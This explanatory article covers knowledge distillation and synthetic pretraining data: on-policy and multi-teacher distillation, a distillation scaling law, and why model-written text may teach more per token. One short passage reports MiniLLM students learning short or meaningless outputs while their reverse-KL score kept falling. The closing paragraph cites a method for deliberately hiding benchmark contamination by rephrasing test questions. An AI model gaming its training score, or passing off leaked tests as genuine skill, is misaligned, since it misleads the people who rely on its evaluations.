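DeepSeek-R1 had already used imitation to prepare for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages and followed instructions poorly, so for R1 the team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples. This version scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, but only 59.0% on the AIME math competition, compared with 77.9%. The examples taught the model how to present its reasoning, but much of its accuracy came from reinforcement learning, which then brought its AIME score back up to 74.0%.

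Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that developers now work on a larger scale but in much the same order. He says imitation matters most in fine-tuning and the last part of base-model training, where it seeds reasoning behaviour. The datasets contain on the order of a million prompts, and good prompts are often harder to get than good answers.

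Imitation is most useful when a developer starts work in a field where others are far ahead. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers lead. As a first step, a developer could collect some physics prompts, get answers from a leading model and fine-tune on them. Reaching the level of strong 2026 open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 takes much more work, including further rounds of generating and filtering data and extensive reinforcement learning.

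Lambert therefore expects imitation to contribute a shrinking share of a finished model's performance. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement over the base model. This forecast is one researcher's judgement, based partly on other companies' models, but Olmo 3's scores and its failure to gain from Qwen3's traces are consistent with it. Epoch AI likewise doubts that imitation alone can produce reasoning across many kinds of task, and expects developers who copy stronger models to also need their own reinforcement learning.

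It is still hard to predict which model will make the best teacher. Lambert reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo both struggled greatly to update their recipes to use the strongest available models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. A developer with access to a leading model's answers may therefore still get a better student by training on an open model's reasoning traces. Recipes in 2026 also increasingly use on-policy distillation, with several teachers for one student.

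## Learning from the teacher's full probabilities

A student that imitates text is trained on only one token at each position, the one the teacher generated. A developer who can run the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every other token, or have the teacher score text that the student generated.

### The distillation loss

A model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If every logit is first divided by a temperature τ, the probabilities become more even when τ is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. Let *p*(*a*) be the teacher's probability for token *a* at that temperature and *q*(*a*) the student's. The loss at one position is

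loss = −τ² × Σ *p*(*a*) log *q*(*a*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the teacher's logits are 4.1 for "tea", 3.7 for "coffee" and 0 for "sand". Suppose also that the untrained student gives each token a probability of one third. At τ = 1, training changes the student's logit for each token in proportion to the token's target probability minus the student's probability for it.

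| Next token | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Push if the teacher wrote "tea" | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.59 | 0.51 | +0.67 | +0.26 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| sand | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

Training on the single token "tea" makes the student less likely to write "coffee", by exactly as much as "sand". From the full probabilities, the student learns that "coffee" is nearly as good as "tea" and that "sand" is almost always wrong. With imitation, it can learn this only over many samples, and most passages appear only once in a training set.

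Hinton and his co-authors used higher temperatures to bring out small differences among unlikely answers, but language models don't seem to need this. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large study mostly by Apple researchers, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1. They reason that an image usually has one true label, while a sentence has many valid continuations, and the teacher's unaltered probabilities already describe those.

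Their students were also well calibrated: tokens they gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Students trained only on the teacher's most probable token were overconfident, and more training made them worse. A developer who generates imitation data at a very low temperature risks the same problem, because the teacher then nearly always outputs its most probable token.

### Access to the probabilities

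Logit distillation usually requires the teacher's weights. According to *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at the time. Sellers of closed models have reason to restrict these probabilities because few customers need the full set and a competitor could use it to copy the model.

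The teacher and student also need compatible vocabularies. If the teacher treats "Dodoma" as one token and the student splits it into "Dod" and "oma", the student has no single-token probability to compare with the teacher's. Developers therefore tend to choose both models from one family, such as Qwen or Llama. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) presents one of several methods for handling mismatched vocabularies. Song and Zheng caution that aligning the two models' token boundaries is not enough to translate the probabilities correctly.

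Storage is another obstacle. The forum post uses the example of a fine-tuning set with 270 million output tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256. At two bytes per probability, the full probabilities take up 63 tebibytes, compared with 1.45 gibibytes for the text. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that the probabilities for a pretraining corpus of two trillion tokens would take up 260 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years.

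Keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens saves space but trains the student to give every other token zero probability. When Busbridge and colleagues kept the top 128, the student's loss rose by 0.11. Giving the real next token 30% of the weight in the loss removed nearly all of that increase. Another method draws a few tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens still appear in the right proportion. The forum post cites a paper in which 12 stored entries per position worked about as well as the full distribution.

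### How errors compound

Full probabilities give the student a better target at each position, but they don't prepare it to continue after its own mistakes. A simple case shows why the total error can grow as ε*T*².

Suppose the student gets a fraction ε of tokens wrong when the preceding text resembles its training data, and gets every token wrong after its first mistake. A mistake at the first of *T* tokens then makes all *T* wrong, and a mistake at the second makes *T* − 1 wrong. The expected number of wrong tokens is about ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or roughly ε*T*²/2. With one mistake per 10,000 tokens, a 100-token answer would contain 0.5 wrong tokens on average and a 1,000-token answer about 50, a hundred times as many for ten times the length. A student that recovered immediately after each mistake would average ε*T* wrong tokens, or 0.01 and 0.1 for the same two lengths.

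Real models do better than this worst case. The students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces often reach the right answer after writing thousands of tokens, perhaps because the traces contain many examples of R1 correcting its own errors.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which can in theory reduce the growth in errors from ε*T*² towards ε*T*. For this to work, according to Song and Zheng, the teacher must be able to recover from the student's mistakes, and the student must learn to follow the teacher's guidance after making them. A strong teacher can't always recover, since it would never have written those mistakes itself. Song and Zheng cite a mathematical study in which a teacher's accuracy at finishing solutions fell as the part written by the student got longer.

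The method also takes little compute per example, because the smaller model generates the text and the teacher only has to process it once. The developer can score unfinished answers, since the score doesn't depend on the final result.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the direction of the comparison. Forward KL, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), weights each token by the teacher's probability *p*. Reverse KL, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), weights it by the student's probability *q*. At τ = 1, the distillation loss above equals forward KL plus a constant. The on-policy score described earlier, the teacher's log probability minus the student's, is a one-token estimate of reverse KL with the sign flipped.

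A student that could match the teacher exactly would bring both to zero. A small student often has to compromise, and then the choice matters. Here are two imperfect students for the cup example:

| | tea | coffee | sand | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

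Forward KL is lower for student A, which covers everything the teacher might write but writes "sand" a quarter of the time. Reverse KL is lower for student B, which almost never writes "coffee" but also rarely writes anything the teacher would not.

Busbridge and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on web text, with a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student. The student's loss was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This was expected because loss on real text heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to things that people write. For a model that solves problems, losing one of two good methods matters much less than writing nonsense.

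Because the student gets little help with tokens it almost never writes, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned its students on teacher text, to give them some chance of writing the right tokens, and then used on-policy distillation. A low reverse KL always means behaviour the teacher finds probable, and the company calls the score "unhackable" in that sense, but probable text can still be useless. Song and Zheng report that in MiniLLM, an early version of the method, students trained without certain safeguards quickly learned to write repetitive, very short or meaningless responses while their reverse KL kept falling.

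### What on-policy distillation saves

The best-known compute figures, which Thinking Machines reproduces, come from Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models. Alibaba began with a student that had already learned from text from a teacher, then continued its training in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
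| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better student than reinforcement learning did, using a tenth of the GPU-hours. That count excludes the teacher's training, which also required reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment and counted the FLOP. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared ways to raise that score to 70%.

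| From 60% to 70% | Teacher's FLOP | Student's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More imitation, up to about 2 million examples | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, about 77,000 prompts | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about 30 times less compute than imitation, or 9 times less if the teacher's text already exists and only the student's training counts for imitation. The imitation row is extrapolated from smaller runs. Both ratios also omit the first 400,000 examples, which both methods need and which took another 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. With these included, on-policy distillation reaches 70% with a little under a quarter of the compute that imitation needs.

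The FLOP count assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but the company used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's finished version of the base model that served as the student, so the experiment used little compute to reproduce an ability that Alibaba had already trained into that model.

### Several teachers for one student

By 2026, developers were using on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills. Reinforcement learning works best when each subject has its own tasks, graders and settings, and training one model on every subject together can improve it in one at the expense of another. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the developer trains a specialist model for each subject and then uses all of them to teach a single student. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models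 trained this way.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Xiaomi's version in *MOPD*. They fine-tune a base model on all the subjects, make copies, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on one subject. The original fine-tuned model is then the student. It answers a mixture of prompts, and for each prompt, the copy trained on that prompt's subject scores every token of the answer.

They compared this with other ways of combining three specialists, all built from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The last column shows the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over the subjects.

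| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 47.8% | 59.6% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, one subject after another | 48.5% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 78% |
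| Imitating the specialists' text | 51.6% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning, all subjects together | 52.7% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

Imitation did well on following instructions. It did worst, relative to the specialists, on software, where answers take many steps. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, though a single comparison can't establish the cause. On MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, the student matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests.

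The student reached its teachers' level after about 25,000 samples for instructions and 30,000 for software, while joint reinforcement learning took 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject. But training the specialists had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 samples per subject, so the total was no lower. The practical gain is that separate teams can train specialists at the same time, and a failed run affects only one specialist.

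A developer still has to balance the subjects. *Open-MOPD* (2026) shows that skills transfer unevenly even when every prompt goes to the right teacher, because longer answers contribute more tokens to the loss. If mathematics answers average 10,000 tokens and instruction answers 500, equal numbers of prompts give mathematics about 95% of the training signal.

Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution they need. DeepSeek merged more than ten teachers into one student, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the full vocabulary. To avoid storing more than 100,000 values per token, it saves the teacher's last internal vector and recomputes the logits when needed. Ma and colleagues found that the one-token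 score worked slightly better than using the teacher's top 64 tokens, keeping 94% of the improvement compared with 91%. Their teachers were all trained from the student's starting model, which probably made the noise easier to tolerate.

The teacher's origin mattered a great deal in their next experiment, which replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model. The student's scores fell to 45.6% on AIME 2025 and 51.6% on AIME 2026, no better overall than before distillation. With the top-64 version, training broke down after about 18 steps and both scores dropped below 1%. At the start of training, the reverse KL between student and teacher was about five times as large with the outside teacher as with the specialist. The researchers kept the settings they had used with the specialist, so gentler ones might have helped.

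Imitation may be the better choice when a larger teacher is much more capable than the student. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) tested a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When the teachers were the same size, every method recovered about 95% to 98% of their skill. When the teachers had 8 billion parameters, imitation recovered 99.3% on a set of agent tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But imitation lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

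### A scaling law for distillation

These results come from particular pairs of models, but a developer planning a pretraining run needs a more general rule. Developers of Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Minitron had reported that distillation during pretraining produced better models, while another group found that it made models worse. Busbridge and colleagues tried to explain when distillation helps.

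They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text from C4. They varied the teacher's size and training, the student's size and the number of tokens, including cases where the teacher was smaller than the student. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on web text that the teacher had not seen. The law they fitted to 697 such runs predicts a student's loss on real text to within about 1%:

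Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here Lₛ is the student's loss, Lₜ is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The paper fits a simpler formula for L₀, with its own constants: L₀ = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

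| | A | B | α | β | γ | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 2,243 | 24,181 | 0.321 | 0.637 | 0.764 | c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090, d₁ = 1.315 |
| Ordinary training | 3,355 | 18,186 | 0.408 | 0.431 | 0.452 | E = 1.220 |

The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a gap. The final bracket makes the gap smaller for larger students and longer training. The factor Lₜ^(−c₀) makes it larger for better teachers, which are harder to copy. The square bracket brings it close to zero when the teacher is weak compared with what the student could learn alone. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through Lₜ, so a large teacher and a small one with the same loss produce equally good students.

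### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the law but raises the shortfall. At some point the shortfall grows faster, and a better teacher gives a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Putting the published constants into the formula gives these losses for a student with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which would reach 2.37 by ordinary training:

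| Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.42 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.4 | 2.35 |

A teacher with a loss of 2.4 harms the student, one with a loss of 1.7 is close to ideal, and at 1.4 nearly all the benefit disappears. The rows for the last two teachers are extrapolations, because by the paper's formula those teachers would be better than any model in the experiments. However, the researchers observed the effect directly in real student models whose loss stopped falling and then rose as their teachers improved.

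To explain the cause, the researchers analysed a simple mathematical case in which each model is a weighted sum of basic patterns and the total weight is limited. A teacher with more patterns than the student puts some of its weight on patterns that the student cannot represent. This leaves less weight for the patterns they share, so the student learns a weakened version of those. The researchers also trained small networks on an artificial task with easy and hard cases. Students got worse when the teacher became too wide, and also when a teacher of fixed size trained on too much data. The gap therefore depends on how much the teacher has learned as well as on its size.

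The gap narrows with more training. According to the forum post, when Google trained Gemma 3, a smaller teacher produced better students for the first tens of billions of tokens, and a larger teacher produced better ones after that. The external teacher in Xiaomi's experiment may have failed for a related reason, or because the two models were trained separately and differed in style.

### When distillation saves compute

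Busbridge and colleagues count the compute used in up to three steps: training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher. Whether distillation beats ordinary training of a student of the same size with the same total compute depends on which of these steps the developer has to carry out.

| Costs counted besides the student's training | Result |
|---|---|
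| None, because the teacher and its stored probabilities already exist | Distillation is better up to a certain compute budget |
| Running an existing teacher | Distillation is better up to a certain compute budget |
| Training a teacher, with its probabilities then free | Ordinary training is better |
| Training a teacher and running it for one student | Ordinary training is better |

Distillation loses its advantage over ordinary training once the student's budget passes a threshold, which is higher for larger students. This happens because distillation helps a student approach the limit set by its size but doesn't raise that limit. With a badly chosen teacher, the student never reaches the limit. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the student's budget is below the threshold and the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching many students.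 A developer who wants one model and has no teacher should train the model directly.

In the paper's main example, distilling a student with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 takes about half the compute and half the tokens of ordinary training. Distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes about three-quarters of the compute and two-thirds of the tokens. The paper labels these cases as including the teacher's training, but its other results rule that out, so they must instead include running an existing teacher.

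By the ordinary-training formula, the 10-billion-parameter model in the example reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 19 billion tokens, or 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and distillation would save about half of that compute. But 19 billion tokens is less than two per parameter, and with unlimited data the model could reach a loss of about 1.78. This saving is therefore for a student that stops training very early by current standards. It also assumes an ideal teacher, small enough to run with little compute but trained on as many as 10¹⁷ tokens, nearly 3,000 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Distilling from a real teacher would probably save less.

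### From probabilities to text

Most developers who learn from somebody else's model have only the text it produces, so it matters whether the law also holds for imitation. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to carry over, but they say they cannot be sure and recommend testing this.

There is some reason to agree with them. Text sampled from the teacher reflects its probabilities on average, and imitation also shows something like a capacity gap. OpenThoughts students, for example, learned better from QwQ-32B than from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. But the specific numbers are unlikely to transfer. One sampled token carries less information than a full distribution, so imitation should need more tokens to reach the same loss. The law also describes students trained on ordinary web pages, whereas imitation uses text the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation differs even more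 because, as Song and Zheng note, the training text changes as the student learns.

The measure of success also differs, since the law predicts loss on web text. Most of the models in the study scored close to chance on MMLU and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so the law is of little use for predicting reasoning ability. Its conclusion that training a teacher for a single student wastes compute assumes that the student could learn the same things directly from human text. But a reasoning teacher may have acquired its skill through reinforcement learning, and its developer may have discarded the wrong answers before training the student. Ordinary training on web pages is then the wrong comparison, and the law can't show which route takes less compute.

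## Why model-written text may teach more per token

Logit distillation can teach a student more at each position because the student sees the teacher's full probabilities. Students trained on rewritten web pages see only text, as in ordinary pretraining, so their gains need another explanation. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a token of model-written text might teach more than a token of web text. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

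### Less noise

A web page may give a useful fact next to a product's serial number. The training loss counts both, so the student uses parameters and training steps on both. A rewrite that drops the serial number leaves more parameters and training steps for the fact. If this effect matters, adding useless text to a training set should make a student learn less from the same useful text.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers drew the details at random, which let them calculate how many bits of knowledge a model stored. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, usually biographies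 from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training.

| Training text | Encounters with each useful fact | Total training | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1× | 100% |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | 8× | As little as 5% |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 24× | 33% |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 80× | 77% |
| 7/8 junk about the same 1,000 people | 100 | 8× | 100% |
| 7/8 junk, useful text tagged | 100 | 8× | 50% |
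| 7/8 junk, useful text tagged | 300 | 24× | 100% |

The model stored less useful knowledge than it would have without the junk, even after 80 times as much training. Highly repetitive junk did no harm, so the damage came from the constant new details in the junk rather than the volume of text. Adding a tag to the start of each useful biography, like the address "wikipedia.org" at the top of a page, removed much of the damage.

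Real web pages contain both kinds of junk. Cookie notices and menus repeat and should do little harm, while product listings with one-off details should do more. Developers filter out most pages before they rewrite any, which removes some of the noise, so this explanation fits the pattern that rewriting brings its largest gains over unfiltered web text. Noise does slow learning, but removing it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, students trained only on clean rewrites should learn fastest, but in Kang and colleagues' experiments they learned no faster than students trained on raw pages.

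### More phrasings of each fact

A training set may state a rare fact only once. A student model trained on that sentence many times can learn to complete it without being able to answer a question about it. If this limits what the model learns, training on several versions of a text should teach it more than the same number of passes over one version.

The clearest test is in an earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. They kept the architecture and training settings the same and varied only the biographies.

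| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on single biographies could complete them almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about them. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, failed in the same way.

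To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read each person's details from the model's internal state partway through a biography. Before any of the six details had appeared, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time. It became reliable only just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently linked the employer to the details that came before it (a person with this birth date and this university works for Meta) instead of to the person's name. After the model was trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could identify nearly every detail from the person's name alone.

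The rewriting model doesn't need to have learned the facts for this to work. Shuffling sentences requires no knowledge, and adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. This may be why small rephrasing models do as well as large ones. In another experiment, training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. Ordinary web text already describes famous people in many ways, so rewriting should help less in real pretraining than it did in these experiments.

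Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives a more realistic comparison. It describes a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. The team continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways, and tested each resulting model on the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
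| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.9% |

Variety appears to explain the smaller part of this gain. The first two models each trained for ten passes on a single version of the text, so the 3.6-point difference between them must come from something else about the rewrite, such as less noise or a clearer layout. Replacing ten passes over one rewrite with one pass over each of ten different rewrites added only 1.6 points, which could partly be chance. In the final training, the team rewrote each collection at most twice.

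Paraphrasing also has limits when the source is small. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how two or three of them are related in it. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every source token.

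Llama correctly answered 39.5% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts before training on the EntiGraph data and 56.2% afterward. Training on the original texts instead lowered its score to 38.2%. Plain paraphrases raised accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph did, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of them. With EntiGraph, accuracy kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. The original Llama scored 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages with each question, so training on EntiGraph text gave about 80% of the improvement that search did.

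Yang and colleagues explain the result as a rearrangement of knowledge. If one page connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model trained on both may never learn how A relates to C. EntiGraph generates text that states this relation. In their mathematical model of the process, the synthetic text contains only relations that follow from chains of relations in the source, so accuracy levels off once the text has covered them all.

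Some of the gain might instead have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. To check, the researchers generated 334 million tokens with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model from the same family as the student. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate, so most of the gain probably came from the source texts.

Varied phrasing is the best-supported explanation for gains in factual knowledge. However, EntiGraph mainly gets more out of each source token, and the student has to train on hundreds of times as many tokens as the source contains to benefit. Only the comparison with paraphrases bears on the value of a training token, and in that comparison varied content mattered more than varied wording.

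### Missing steps written out

Human writers leave out what they expect readers to fill in. A mathematics page may go from one equation to another three steps later, and a student model has to predict the second equation without seeing the steps in between. Text that includes those steps replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones. Adding steps should help more than rewording the text, and it should help most with reasoning.

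Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, had GPT-4o-mini insert missing background and reasoning between the parts of mathematical web pages. They then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the result. It scored 25.4% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. Training on step-by-step paraphrases gave 19.4%, so about 14 points of the 20-point gain came from rewriting the pages as worked reasoning and six from adding what the writers had left out.

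GPT-4o-mini is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, so its insertions could also have passed on new knowledge. Ruan and colleagues partly addressed this by having TinyLlama write its own insertions. After a small amount of initial supervision, it sampled several insertions for each passage and trained on the ones that best accounted for the real text around them. It improved over at least three rounds. Part of the gain probably also comes from the trained model writing out its reasoning at test time before it answers.

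An artificial task gives an idea of how much compute a missing step can add. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a cellular automaton, a fixed rule that repeatedly turns one row of black and white cells into another. A model had to predict the final row from a starting row with some cells hidden. The compute it needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. One would expect this if the model had to consider every possible combination of colors for the hidden cells, because one cell has two possibilities and eight cells have 256.

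But harder text can also teach more. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues wrote out chess games with either the moves first or the final board first. Inferring the moves from the board is hard, whereas working out the board from the moves is simple. The models predicted the board-first version less well, but with enough compute they learned more structure from it. Writing out every step may therefore be best for students with little compute, but it could deprive a well-trained student of useful practice at inference.

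Some of these gains may instead come from training on more tokens about certain subjects. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) describes adding a model's reasoning to the end of each document. This reasoning tends to be longer for difficult and valuable documents, so the student trains on more tokens about their subjects. The benefit of supplying missing steps also seems to depend on the subject. It was large in Ruan's mathematics experiment, but removing the reasoning traces from SYNTH barely changed the students' multiple-choice scores.

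### Selection by a reliable check

A student model can surpass its teacher if the teacher's answers are checked before the student trains on them. Suppose the teacher gives five different answers to a problem equally often, and one of them is right. A student that imitates all five will be right 20% of the time. If a program checks the answers and keeps only the right one, the student will learn to give that one every time. The check adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about this problem that the teacher's samples alone did not contain.

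The blogger dblalock argued that if a teacher sometimes produces every kind of example the developer wants, a good enough filter can turn its output into an unlimited supply of them. dblalock used this argument to explain why some papers reported large gains from generated data while others reported none. If the argument is right, a very weak teacher will be wasteful however good the filter is, a better filter will produce better students, and filtering will matter less when the teacher's raw output is already close to what the developer wants.

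The Gemma experiments support the second prediction, because the smaller model's solutions lost their advantage as training data when nobody checked them against an answer key. The OpenThoughts results seem to contradict it, because no method of filtering mathematics answers beat random selection. Those results fit the third prediction if DeepSeek-R1's answers were good enough without a filter. But a theory that fits both sets of results is hard to refute unless someone measures in advance how close the teacher's output is to the target.

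The check has to come from outside the model. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a judge model that decided whether responses met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements itself, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge rejected more of them each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible, so nobody reading only those would have noticed the drift.

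An imperfect outside check can still help. Li and colleagues argue that random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias accumulates. If the check rewards a pattern simpler than the intended skill, such as a particular style, the student will probably learn that pattern first.

Selection best explains how a student can surpass its teacher in mathematics or programming, where developers can check answers and keep the right ones, even if the teacher finds them only occasionally. It explains little of the gain from rewriting web pages, because developers remove failed rewrites but usually can't check whether the statements in the rest are true.

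### More predictable text

Even a perfect model can't predict every word in a text, because some choices, such as "big" or "large", aren't determined by what comes before. Models tend to choose common wording, so their text should contain fewer of these arbitrary choices. More of each training update would then reflect patterns that the student can learn. This is different from removing noise because it concerns the wording of a text, not its content.

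A direct test would train student models on the same facts in more predictable and less predictable wording, keeping the variety and level of detail the same. The evidence so far is less direct. Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited compute can extract, which they call epiplexity, and randomness. To measure them, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the details it fails to predict. The size of that model is the epiplexity, and the unpredicted details count as randomness.

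They measured both parts by training language models on three cellular automata. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the model learned quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Rule 30 produces output that looks random, and the model made no progress. Rule 54 produces a mixture of the two, and the model kept improving as it trained. Predictable text can be poor training data because a model may quickly learn all its patterns.

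Results with real text are mixed. *It's All Training* reports curves fitted to three training runs, which level off at a lower loss on SYNTH than on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. But the losses come from different texts, so the lower loss may only mean that SYNTH is easier to predict. Niklaus and colleagues found that a rephraser with very regular output produced worse student models than a less consistent one. Predictable wording may contribute to the gains, but of these explanations, it has the least evidence.

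### Could the tests explain the gains?

Some or all of the apparent gain could also come from how researchers measure it. Many rewriting prompts turn pages into questions and answers, and most tests consist of questions. Maini and colleagues attribute part of their students' advantage to learning the question-and-answer format during pretraining.

The experiments with invented people suggest that this effect is large and involves more than format. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. It learned the answers to the training questions first and only later connected them to the biographies, which the researchers compare to "studying to pass the test". But the model had never seen questions about the people in the test, so practice with questions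 had changed how it stored facts from ordinary text.

The format of model-written text can't explain why training on it improves predictions of ordinary documents. After 150 billion tokens, Maini and colleagues' student had lower average perplexity on the Pile than a student trained on raw C4 for twice as long. Kang and colleagues also measured their speed-ups by loss on human-written text. The comparison between SYNTH and web text is weaker evidence, because the models trained on web text scored close to chance.

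Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. A web page used as a seed may contain questions from a test, or the teacher may have memorised them during its own training. Developers usually look for leaks by searching for matching words, so a pipeline that rewords text could hide leaked questions by accident. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) describes how a developer could do this deliberately, by having GPT-4 rephrase test questions and then fine-tuning a model on the results.

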